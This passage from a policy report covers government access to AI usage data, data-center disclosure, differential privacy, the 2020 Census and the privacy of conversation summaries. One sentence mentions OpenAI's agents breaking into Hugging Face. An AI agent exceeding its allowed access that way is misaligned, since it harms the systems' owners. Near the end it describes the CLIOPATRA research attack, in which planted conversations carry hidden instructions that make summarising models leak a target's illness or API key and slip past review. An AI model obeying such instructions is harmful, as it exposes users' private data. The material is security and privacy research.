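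Investigators already use these records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes an arson prosecution over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, in which the charging documents cite the defendant's questions to ChatGPT about fires and cigarettes. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) analyses the first known federal warrant for an OpenAI user's data, and notes that courts may have sealed earlier ones. In that case, the user had shared some prompts with an undercover officer, and investigators wanted OpenAI to identify the user.

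In November 2026 the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, academics and civil-society organisations, published its discussion of such requests. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports that speakers considered the warrant well targeted because it helped solve a child abuse case. But they worried about the technique, a reverse search, which starts with a text and looks for the person who wrote it. A government could just as easily use it to find everyone who had asked about a protest or an abortion.

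Besides prompts, AI companies may also hold private messages, browsing history, screenshots and passwords, since an agent connected to someone's email and browser can have access to them. The digital-rights group EFF compares a chat thread to a diary and fears that people will stop asking chatbots for help if officials can read their conversations without a warrant.

One speaker at the discussion pointed out that a company can only hand over what it has kept and can link to a user. The police must now go to the company, usually with a warrant, and the company can challenge the request in court. If a regulator held copies of the conversations, officials could run a reverse search on their own system, and only the law governing that system would stop them.

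### Two breaches of government records

A central store is also attractive to thieves. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which vetted people for federal jobs, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The records listed foreign contacts, debts and mental-health treatment. About 1.8 million of these people had never applied for a check. Most of them were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who cannot change them as they would a password.

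In the second breach, in 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system that listed companies use to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They stole test filings, some of which contained earnings that companies had not yet announced. According to charges the commission brought in 2019, traders used the stolen files to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

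Companies get hacked too, but a government copy of their data gives thieves a second target that combines the secrets of several rivals. Evidence that a frontier developer was about to release a model, or had just lost control of one, could be worth as much to a trader as an earnings report.

Supporters of monitoring reply that a government can collect totals, leave the conversations themselves with the companies, and set a date for deleting whatever it receives. A deletion date would have reduced the personnel office's losses, since the office held records of background checks going back to 2000. It would not have helped in the EDGAR breach, because the traders wanted filings that were only hours or days old. For commercial secrets, it is safer to collect the figures after a delay, as the Workforce Transparency Act would.

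Totals also have a drawback, since regulators cannot tell from them why C's incident rate is so high. Lu concedes that the less regulators receive, the less useful monitoring becomes. If contents stay with the companies, a regulator investigating a serious incident can still seek a warrant for the few conversations that matter. Requiring a warrant seems reasonable for ordinary monitoring, but getting one would take too long in an emergency, for which the Stored Communications Act already has an exception.

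### Whom confidentiality protects

The opposite objection is that privacy can be an excuse. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that programmers can design software to reduce the burden a law places on them. His example was file-sharing networks, whose designers tried to stay outside copyright law. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies can use privacy technology in the same way. For instance, a messaging company that cannot read its users' messages also saves the expense of answering subpoenas for those messages.

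In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match online advertising with purchases in shops. They used an encryption method that finds the records two parties have in common without revealing the rest to either party. Google could say that neither company saw the other's personal data, yet it learned whether people who saw an advertisement went on to buy the product.

Google also used the argument against regulators. In its 2021 comments on the draft EU AI Act, it urged lawmakers to prioritize privacy technologies such as federated learning, which trains a model on users' devices and collects only the resulting updates. It added that developers using these technologies would find it hard to give authorities the direct access to datasets that the draft required. The final Act has no explicit exemption for these technologies.

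Yew and Judge's criticism applies even when the tools protect people. A company can choose a design that protects its users and then cite that design as the reason it cannot answer a regulator. Keeping business customers' conversations in the customers' own storage could have this effect, whatever OpenAI and Anthropic intended. The criticism is a good reason to settle, before companies build their systems, what a regulator may ask. It is a weaker reason to reject privacy technology, because an enclave can help a regulator that has the right to run its questions there.

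### Publishing data centers' electricity and water use

Senator Warner would have data centers publish information instead of keeping it confidential. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), his bill S. 5054, would require large sites to report publicly on their monthly electricity and water use, as well as their peak demand, emissions and hours on backup power. New sites would send estimates 180 days before opening. The bill would also withhold a tax break from AI data centers that lack a green-building certificate.

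Supporters argue mainly on behalf of people who live near data centers. Senator Mark Warner complained that a community often "may not know what the local government has given up" to attract a data center (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). NCEL (2026), an association of environmentally minded state legislators, found that secrecy agreements between AI companies and local governments often prevent states from assessing a site's impact. S. 5054 would void such agreements only where they block a disclosure that the bill requires, so companies could keep other terms secret.

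The figures would also help anyone who monitors AI. Suppose a site reports 57,600 megawatt-hours for a 30-day month, an average of 80 megawatts. The site must also report its power usage effectiveness, which is its total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. If that ratio is 1.25, the computers drew 64 megawatts. At 1.6 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, the site was running about 40,000 chips. Officials could check the electricity figure with the utility, which the bill would protect from lawsuits for breaking a secrecy agreement.

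A rival could do the same calculation, but only after a long delay. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due by December 31, so January's figure might appear 23 months later. By then it would reveal little about a forthcoming model.

Under the bill, a data center that serves both the federal government and private customers would report only what the White House budget office prescribed, with exemptions for national security. Big cloud companies sell to the government, so this gap could include many of the sites that matter most for AI. King & Spalding also note that the bill does not say which federal agency would collect the fines.

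Other legislators have similar plans. Nebraska passed a law this year that requires data centers to report their water and energy use annually to a state department and a legislative committee. A bill from Representative Eugene Vindman would have the federal Energy Information Administration publish each site's owner and its energy and water use. Companies would also have to reveal whether a site's owners had signed secrecy agreements with public officials, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to report (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). In December Representative Debbie Dingell proposed a federal permit system in which developers would disclose a project's expected demand and residents could comment before a decision (Edwards, 2026, *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*).

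### What publication could cost

Defenders of confidential reporting have two replies. One is that people report incidents less candidly if they expect to read about them in the news, which is also why aviation protects those who report safety problems. An incident report depends on someone at the company deciding that an event counts and describing it honestly. Candor matters much less for electricity data, because a meter records the same number whether or not anyone publishes it.

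The other reply is that publication can help attackers, which is true of both S. 5054 and detailed incident reports. The bill would publish each site's backup capacity and fuel reserves, and a saboteur could use these figures to estimate how long the site would last without outside power. The bill's security exemptions apply only to sites that serve the federal government. Congress could remove the backup and fuel figures without weakening the case for publishing electricity and water use.

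The two objections apply to different kinds of data:

| Data | The case for collecting less | The case for publishing more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Applies fully | Does not apply |
| Computing rented by a named customer | Fourth Amendment probably no obstacle, but the Stored Communications Act may require a legal order | Weak, since rivals would benefit most |
| Incident reports | Applies to users' messages and to forced opinions about a model's abilities | Applies to counts and summaries, not to methods of attack |
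| A developer's total hours of use | Applies only to the risk of theft | Applies, after a delay |
| A site's electricity and water use | Hardly applies | Applies fully |

Neither objection gives a regulator much reason to go without a developer's total hours of use and number of incidents, which are needed to calculate an incident rate.

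## How much accuracy differential privacy and suppression cost

A regulator that holds the developers' hours of use and incident counts can work with the exact figures, but publishing totals can reveal information about individual developers. In the invented industry of five developers, B can learn something about A by subtracting its own hours from the total. To prevent this, an agency can add random noise, publish less detail or withhold the figure (suppression). The published statistics lose little accuracy or detail when thousands of companies contribute to a figure, but a great deal when only five do.

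### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one contributor's data can change what an agency publishes. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that are the same except that one contributor is missing from D′. The agency runs a program M, which calculates a statistic and adds noise. M is differentially private if, for every set S of results it might publish,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

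and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and the agency chooses ε (epsilon). With an epsilon of 1, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the contributor's data as without them.

This also limits what a reader can infer. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain incident is in the records. The last column shows how high that chance could rise after the reader sees the published figure, whatever else the reader knows.

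| Epsilon | Largest ratio of probabilities | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 17.14 (people in the 2020 US Census) | 28 million | 99.999996% |

Differential privacy limits only what a reader learns from the contributor's own data. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021) gives the example of Alice, who wants to know how Bob answered the 2010 census question on race. Bob lived in Montana, where 89.4% of people described themselves as white alone, so Alice could make a good guess even if Bob had never filled in the form, and differential privacy does not prevent this. An AI developer may mind such guesses more than Bob would, because it could lose customers over a finding that agents in its industry often fail, even if its own records were not in the data.

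To decide how much noise to add, the agency works out the statistic's sensitivity, the most that one contributor could change it. The agency often draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. It sets the distribution's scale, a measure of its width, to the sensitivity divided by epsilon (ε). The probability of a noise value x is proportional to e<sup>−|x|/scale</sup>. If one contributor moves the true answer by the full sensitivity, the probability of any result therefore changes by a factor of at most e<sup>sensitivity/scale</sup>, which is e<sup>ε</sup>. The noise's standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 1.41 times the scale.

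If the agency answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise each time, a reader could average the answers to remove most of the noise. The agency therefore sets a privacy budget, a total epsilon for everything it publishes from the same records. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains that the epsilons of separate queries add up. If ten tables split a budget of 1 equally, each gets 0.1 and needs ten times as much noise as a single table that used the whole budget.

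### Protecting a user, an incident or a company

The cost depends mostly on whose contribution the agency wants to hide. These are the figures for the five developers, with a total epsilon of 1:

| Who or what is protected | True figure | Sensitivity | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 100 million hours | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| One incident, in a single table | 15 incidents | 1 incident | 1.4 incidents |
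| One incident, in ten tables | 15 incidents | 1 incident | 14 incidents in each table |
| One company | 100 million hours | 60 million hours | 85 million hours |

Protecting each user with differential privacy barely reduces accuracy, provided that nobody adds more than 10 hours to the total. An error of 14 hours in 100 million would disappear in rounding. Each person gets weaker protection if the agency applies the guarantee to a smaller unit, such as a message. OpenAI Signals applies its epsilon of 2 to each message, so someone with ten messages in a month's sample has a guarantee no stronger than an epsilon of 20.

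A single table of incidents would also be usable. About 95% of the time, a true count of 15 would be published as a number between 12 and 18, which gives a rate of 0.12 to 0.18 incidents per million hours instead of the true 0.15. But a regulator would probably want to break incidents down by categories such as cause, region and severity. With ten such tables, the count of 15 could easily be published as 1 or 29. Bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise can help an agency that publishes hundreds of tables, because it grows only with the square root of their number, but it adds a tiny chance that the privacy guarantee fails. With ten tables, it would reduce the noise little or not at all.

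If a regulator protects individual incidents, each quarter's new incidents can have their own privacy budget, because each incident happens only once. If it protects companies instead, it would have to divide one budget among all its quarterly reports, because a company contributes data every quarter.

Even one report that protects companies would be nearly useless here. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest contribution any company could make. The regulator would cap contributions at, say, 60 million hours, and would have to choose the cap without looking at A's records, because otherwise the cap would reveal A's size. The published total would then be wrong by more than 40 million hours about half the time, and it would be negative about 9% of the time.

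Lowering the cap to 10 million hours would cut the standard deviation to 14 million. But the regulator would then count only 10 million hours each for A, B and C, and the total before noise would fall from 100 million to 35 million. A larger epsilon would also reduce the noise, but cutting the standard deviation to 10 million hours would require an epsilon of about 8.5, which allows a probability ratio of nearly 5,000.

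In an industry where 1,000 hospitals use AI for a total of 100 million hours and none uses it for more than 200,000, hiding any one hospital at an epsilon of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 280,000 hours, or 0.3% of the total. But A accounts for most of the five developers' total, so the regulator cannot hide A without also hiding the total.

### Rules for withholding business figures

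Statistical agencies protected business figures long before differential privacy existed. Under their simplest rule, a minimum count, they publish a figure only if enough companies contributed to it, for example at least three. With only two, each could work out the other's figure exactly. The industry total passes because five companies contributed to it.

Under a dominance rule, an agency withholds a total if the largest companies supply too much of it. The limit might be 80% for the top two companies. A and B together supply 85% of the hours, so the agency would withhold that total, but it could publish it if the limit were 90%.

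The p-percent rule asks how closely the second-largest company could estimate the largest company's figure. If T is the total and x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are the two largest contributions, the agency withholds T when

T − x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> < (p/100) × x<sub>1</sub>

B subtracts its own 25 million hours from the total of 100 million and estimates A's hours at 75 million. That is 15 million above A's true figure of 60 million, because B cannot separate A's hours from those of C, D and E. The error is 25% of A's figure, so the agency would publish the total if p were 20 but not if p were 30.

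An agency that uses this rule has good reason to keep p secret. If B knew that p was 20, it could infer from the total's publication that the other three developers supply at least a fifth as much as A. Since A and those three together supply 75 million hours, B could work out that A supplies at most 62.5 million, which is only 2.5 million above A's actual figure.

Withholding one figure is often not enough. Suppose the regulator also publishes hours by region, and A supplies 8 million hours in the West, B 3 million and E 0.5 million. B could use the western total to estimate A's hours there to within 0.5 million, or about 6%, so the regulator withholds that total too.

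| Region | True hours (millions) | West withheld | East withheld too |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| South | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| East | 13.5 | 13.5 | – |
| West | 11.5 | – | – |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the third column, anyone can subtract the three published regions from the total and recover 11.5. The regulator therefore has to withhold a second region's figure, even if it would have been safe to publish. Readers then know only that the East and West add up to 25 million hours. In a table with many categories, protecting one sensitive figure can mean withholding several harmless ones.

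Readers can also subtract figures in one publication from those in another. If A later announced its western hours to investors, or a state published its own totals, readers could combine those figures with the regulator's table. Suppression rules do not limit what readers could learn this way, whereas differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever else becomes public.

For an industry with five developers, though, a broad range is probably more useful than either method. The regulator could report that agents worked between 75 and 125 million hours. B could conclude only that A accounts for at most 100 million of those hours, and everyone else would still learn roughly how big the industry is. A range offers no mathematical guarantee, and a move from one range to the next would reveal more than usual if readers knew which company had grown.

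### California's yearly incident report

California will soon face this problem with real incidents. From January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires its Office of Emergency Services to send the governor and legislature a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law sets no minimum number of incidents or companies that a published figure must cover, and it does not specify how the office should anonymise the information.

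Only a few companies train models above the law's threshold, and the definition of an incident excludes most failures. Suppose the office reviewed three incidents in a year, one from company B and two from company C. Under a rule that required data from at least three companies, it could not publish even the total. If it published a breakdown by type, B could subtract its own incident to learn what types of incidents had occurred elsewhere, and might be able to identify the company responsible from news coverage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the public knew which company had built them, so removing OpenAI's name from a summary would not have concealed its identity.

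Adding noise would be worse. With an epsilon of 1 and results rounded to whole numbers, the report would show at least one incident in about 30% of years that had none. Few legislators would accept a report that regularly showed near-catastrophes that hadn't happened. This much noise would also hide only a single incident. If C could have reported up to five, hiding C's contribution would require noise with a standard deviation of about 7.

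The office would do better to publish the exact number of incidents with very little detail about each, and to pool several years of incidents before breaking them down by cause. If the published total is three and developer B had one of the incidents, B can infer that other developers had two, but not which developers. This protection is weaker than a promise of anonymity, and developers should know that before they file. The public would learn little about what went wrong, so detailed lessons would have to reach other developers through a confidential channel.

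### The 2020 Census

The largest test of differential privacy so far was the 2020 US Census, which counted more than 331 million people. States use its figures to draw voting districts, and governments use them to allocate hundreds of billions of dollars. From 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau protected people's privacy mainly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. It kept the details secret, so outsiders could not measure how much the swapping distorted the results.

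The Bureau changed its method because it had published so many tables that someone could reconstruct individual answers from them. Its handbook compares this to solving a Sudoku puzzle, because each published number narrows down the missing ones. An attacker could then match the reconstructed records with a commercial database to add names.

The new program, TopDown, added noise to counts for the nation, states, counties and smaller areas, down to census blocks. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and small areas added up to larger ones. In the handbook's invented example, a block has one child and nine adults. The noise changes these to −1 and 10, and the adjustment turns them into 0 and 11. The Bureau left each state's total population exact, so the noise could not change how many seats a state had in Congress. It also left the number of homes in each block exact.

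Choosing epsilon took years of argument. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* describes two versions of the Census Bureau's April 2021 test data, with epsilons of 4.5 and 12.2. In places with at least 500 people, the Bureau wanted the share of the largest racial or ethnic group to be within five percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time. That June, after local governments, tribes and other users asked for more accuracy, the Census Bureau (2021) raised epsilon to a final 19.61 for the redistricting data (17.14 for people and 2.47 for homes). Moving from 12.2 to 19.61 loosened the mathematical limit on privacy risk by a factor of about 1,650.

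The noise still distorted figures for small places the most, because it did not shrink with the population. Five extra people are 0.05% of a town of 10,000 but 5% of a village of 100. According to the Census Bureau, block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks) needed about 450 to 499 people before their figures on demographic groups were reliable, while towns and other places needed 200 to 249. In 392,921 blocks, or 4.8%, the published data showed people living in households but no occupied homes. Only 223 block groups, or 0.09%, had this problem.

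Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, made the first independent estimate of the error introduced by TopDown and swapping. They could not see the confidential records, but they knew the statistical properties of the noise. They used 2010 census data that the Bureau had run through TopDown twice, the noisy counts before TopDown adjusted them, and the official results, which contained swapped records. The two methods were about equally accurate. On average, neither noticeably raised or lowered counts, and the errors were generally no larger than those from missed people and unanswered questions. Errors could be substantial for small populations, and both methods were less accurate for Hispanic and multiracial groups.

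These results answer one of the main criticisms, at least for averages. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) had found that an earlier version of TopDown, in its output, moved people from racially and politically mixed areas to more uniform ones. The Bureau changed the adjustment step before it produced the final data. But averages over thousands of areas can still hide local errors that matter when drawing a district boundary.

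Other critics thought the final version protected people too little. The demographer Steven Ruggles told the Associated Press, in a story carried by News Center Maine, that "the inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless." As the table above shows, the guarantee at an epsilon of 17.14 is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. Actual protection may be much better, since epsilon describes only the worst case, but the National Academies concluded that the actual level was "harder to know" at such high values. The Bureau could fairly claim that it had made its method public without losing accuracy compared with swapping, but its claim to have given each person a strong mathematical guarantee was weaker.

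### The courts and the 2030 Census

Alabama, one of its congressmen and two voters sued in March 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) denied an injunction that June. The three judges found that the law on census methods did not let a state sue, and that the other plaintiffs could not show harm before the Bureau released the data. They also noted that the plaintiffs had waited years to sue after the Bureau announced its plan in 2017. The case ended that September without a decision on whether the method was lawful, and the plaintiffs remained free to sue again, as Levitt (2021) records in *Alabama v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce II (Raimondo)*.

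A later challenge, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, began in September 2025. The court dismissed it in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. They filed a new complaint, mainly about how the Bureau had filled in missing answers, and the court dismissed it in July because they lacked standing. They have appealed to the Supreme Court. Neither court decided whether the Bureau may add noise to census results.

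The Commerce Department's ban on noise has settled the matter for now. It took effect in June 2026, while the second case was still before the lower court. Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes accuracy a primary objective and gives preference to what it calls coarsening, which includes rounding, ranges and broader categories. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that Census officials defended the order at a statistics conference in August as a way to maintain public trust, because noise is hard to explain to users. The officials also said that the ban covers differential privacy and swapping, and that it covers synthetic data in most published products.

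The objection is that unaltered figures give users more accuracy only if the Bureau can publish them. The last redistricting data without noise came from the 1980 census. Officials told the conference that those files had less detail on race, no counts of people old enough to vote, and block figures for only some areas. Brookings' *What's the noise?* makes a similar point about the order, that the alternative to noisy data may be less data rather than perfect data. In 2021 the Census Bureau said that modern computing had made the methods of 2010 and earlier ineffective against re-identification. It can use older methods safely if it publishes fewer and broader tables, but users would then have no accurate neighbourhood figures.

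It is not yet clear how much detail will disappear. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reported from the conference that the Bureau would not discontinue any data products, but Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported that officials had confirmed they would stop publishing entire data sets. Both could be right if a product survives with fewer tables. Two days after the session, the Bureau indefinitely delayed one-year results from the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households.

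In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau promises to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, so that users can comment before it chooses its methods. Jarosz and colleagues say the trial will include a simulated version of the confidential records, which outside researchers can use to test both accuracy and privacy protection. They also describe leaked plans in which the ban is the justification for dropping questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the main census form.

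### Business statistics after the ban

The ban affects business data unevenly. The Census Bureau already protects most of its economic indicators by suppression, and will return to that method for its Quarterly Financial Report. It has used noise to protect County Business Patterns, which counts workplaces, jobs and pay by county and industry, and is looking for alternatives. Before the order, the Bureau had also prepared demonstration tables that applied provable privacy guarantees to business data. The page that presents them, *Data Privacy on Businesses & the Economy*, now carries a notice that its information is out of date.

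The lost method matters for AI because it can add less noise to company figures than differential privacy requires. An agency can multiply each company's figure by a secret random factor close to 0.9 or 1.1 before adding them up. For the five developers, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of about 7 million hours instead of 85 million. If the agency reused each company's factor in every release, nobody could remove the noise by averaging the releases. A's rivals could still estimate its hours, though only to within about 10%, and the method offers no formal guarantee.

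The Census Bureau could not publish AI usage figures protected in this way. An outside economist working in one of its research data centers could, because the order exempts such studies if they carry a disclaimer that the views are the author's own. The order does not bind the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is in a different department and would publish developers' figures under the Workforce Transparency Act.

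## Whether summaries of conversations protect the people in them

Statisticians developed noise and suppression for numbers, but Anthropic Insights also produces sentences that describe what groups of people asked Claude. A sentence can reveal someone's illness even if noise is added to the count beside it. Anthropic relies on layers of filters to prevent this. Claude leaves private details out of its summaries, the system drops small groups, and a model checks the final descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues chose filters because mathematical guarantees are hard to apply to free text. They acknowledged that no single layer is perfect and that several might fail on the same conversation. Google researchers have since built systems that offer a mathematical guarantee but produce somewhat less detailed summaries.

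### Anthropic's tests and the Imperial College audit

In the 2024 tests, a model read material from 5,000 conversations and scored it from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3, which meant the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people, was acceptable. Almost all the final descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. To check the scorer, Tamkin and colleagues gave it 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details such as names and addresses. It classified 98% of them correctly. The scorer is therefore good at detecting obvious identifiers, but the test is weaker evidence that it can detect details that only someone who knows the person, such as an employer, would recognize.

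In 2026 Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the results of its pilot with outside researchers. The lab had two weeks, the group descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available. It could not identify any users, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and to try the lab's method on future releases before publishing them.

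The lab worked from Anthropic's threat model, which sets out what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. It covers four harms: linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude, learning a sensitive fact about them, learning a sensitive fact about a small group such as a local congregation, and exposing an organisation's secrets. The imagined attacker is a competent outsider who knows how the system works and can use the best AI models and any public information. Anthropic based this standard partly on British and European guidance. An attack can succeed without singling anyone out. If a conversation is about how to end a relationship, for example, narrowing the candidates to 20 real people may be enough.

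This is a demanding standard, and the audit is good evidence that readers of the pilot data cannot easily identify anyone in them. But the pilot covered only consumers. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a description could expose a company's internal software, because many unrelated users would have to be using that software. If the sample included business customers, thousands of employees at one company could meet a minimum number of accounts on their own.

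The Imperial team also received finished descriptions, so it could not test what happens when an attacker tampers with the conversations that go into them.

### Planting conversations to expose someone else's

*CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tests that kind of tampering. For the paper, researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside and Google built a local copy of Anthropic's system so that no real user was at risk. They mixed public chatbot conversations with an artificial one in which a person describes a medical problem. The attacker knows that person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn which of 47 illnesses they have. The researchers repeated this for 100 artificial targets.

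The attacker sends the chatbot a batch of conversations that mention facts they already know about the target, so that the system is likely to group these conversations with the target's. The attacker's conversations also contain hidden instructions telling the models that write the summaries to report the target's illness. The batch is one conversation short of the minimum group size. If the target's conversation joins the group, the system publishes a description, which may name the illness. Otherwise, it drops the group. A minimum of 50 is meant to hide each person among 49 others, but it fails here because the attacker wrote the other 49 conversations.

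The attack's best-known result, recovery of the medical history in up to 65% of cases, comes from a copy that ran on Qwen models. The attacker answered only when a description seemed to reveal the illness. This happened for 65% of the targets, and 98.4% of those answers were correct. Against a copy that ran on Claude models, the attacker could answer for only 17% of the targets, but every answer was correct. A model that guessed every target's illness from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time. When the attacker guessed this way for the remaining targets, it succeeded against the Claude copy 34% of the time, or 39% when a language model interpreted the descriptions.

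The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew, because the planted ones were less likely to end up in the target's group. These are the results for the Claude version:

| Conversations analysed | Symptoms the attacker knew | Targets whose illness the attack revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

With 100,000 conversations, the attacker's answers were still all correct, but they covered only two of the 100 targets. Each study in Anthropic's pilot analysed about 250,000 conversations.

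The filters did little to stop the attack once the planted conversations were grouped with the target's. In the Claude version, the first summaries still included the illness for 49 of the 100 targets. Tamkin and colleagues found private details in only 1.5% of such summaries, but they used ordinary conversations and scored how easily a reader could identify someone, so they might not have counted an unnamed person's illness.

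The automated privacy check has the same weakness. Across four versions of the system, the attack produced 163 descriptions that revealed a target's illness. The check flagged none of them and gave 57.7% its top score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names, that age and sex were common facts, and that the illnesses were generic. Those reasons would be sound if the reader were a stranger, but this attacker already knew the target's name and was missing only the illness. Under Anthropic's own threat model, learning such a fact is a harm.

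The researchers also tried to get past human reviewers by disguising the leaked illness inside an innocent-looking description. Against the Claude version, this worked for 25% of targets, compared with 26% without the disguise. About 15% of the disguised descriptions still contained a target's age, sex or symptoms, but the researchers did not test whether Anthropic's staff would notice anything odd.

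Business secrets are also at risk. Another test targeted programmers who had pasted an API key (a password for software) into a request. The attack recovered the key in 56 of 100 cases. The artificial requests specified that the key should appear exactly as written, which may have made the first summary more likely to include it.

Summaries that quote people can leak private information even without an attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) hid invented email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then grouped and summarised the conversations. When the summaries quoted example messages, strings leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Only about 3% of the strings leaked, so an auditor who looked up a few of them would probably have missed the leak.

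Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. This stopped the leaks but reduced the published groups from 54 to 32. The result is weak evidence that filters work, because the deletion rules included patterns that matched the planted strings. Anthropic's system paraphrases instead of quoting, which is safer, although the open-source project's phrases survived the paraphrasing.

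### Would anyone do it?

In its threat model, Anthropic says that planting conversations is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The company publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a big enough group, and pass automated and human review. The local copy made some of this easier. For example, it set only a minimum number of conversations per group, while Anthropic also sets a minimum number of accounts.

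Random sampling alone makes the attack much harder. If a study samples one conversation in 100, the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 for 49 to be selected. The target's own conversation would have only a 1% chance of selection, so at the 2% success rate in the table, the attack would work about once in 5,000 attempts.

*CLIOPATRA* replies that Anthropic is now giving outsiders both the means and a motive. An outside researcher, or a friend of one, may know a study's design before it starts and will see its results. Anthropic considered dishonest researchers but decided that their only opportunity was to slip a malicious question past its staff. It did not consider a researcher who asks an honest question and plants conversations to match. Such a person might even guess which dates will be sampled, since METR's sample was chosen to straddle the release of a new Claude model. The paper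 cites Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely send as many conversations as the attack would need.

Anthropic's argument is more convincing for a broad study of consumers, because a 1 in 5,000 chance of learning a stranger's illness is not worth the effort of creating thousands of fake conversations. The argument is weaker for the studies a government might commission. A regulator investigating AI use in one region's hospitals might have only 10,000 conversations to analyse and good reason to include them all. That would remove the protection sampling provides, and the attack's success rate could be closer to 8% than to 2%. The targets might also include a politician or a company with a valuable secret, and an attacker would go to more trouble to learn about them.

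### Systems with a mathematical guarantee

A filter's protection also depends on the model it uses. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* points out that this protection may weaken as models change. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee comes from the noise and holds however the model behaves.

In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply differential privacy to summaries of conversations. Their system works like this:

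1. A model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries. It adds noise when it chooses the centre of each group.
2. It adds noise to the group sizes and drops groups that then appear too small.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
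4. Another model writes a description of the group from its most common keywords alone.

The last model never receives a conversation, so instructions hidden in one cannot reach it. A planted conversation can at most slightly change some noisy counts.

The descriptions lose a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues ran the system on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics in unprotected summaries it also found. The total epsilon in this table is the sum of the epsilon values they used for each step.

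| Total epsilon | Share of topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Urania loses most of the topics before its formal protection becomes strong. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 in the second row to 300 in the last. Even an epsilon of 5 is a loose guarantee, since it could let a reader's suspicion rise from 50% to 99%.

The surviving descriptions can also be wrong. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected system filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. When Liu and colleagues had a language model compare the two kinds of summary, it chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but they suspect that people would be more likely than the model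 to notice the missing detail.

Urania protected people better in practice than its epsilon suggests. *CLIOPATRA* tested an attack on a version with an epsilon of 25, which formally guarantees almost no privacy. When Urania ran on Claude models, the attacker's answers were correct 48% of the time, compared with 100% against the copy of Anthropic's system. The noise sometimes put an unrelated illness into a description, so the attacker could no longer tell which answers to trust. At an epsilon of 50, the attacker's answers were correct 65% of the time with Claude and 100% with Qwen.

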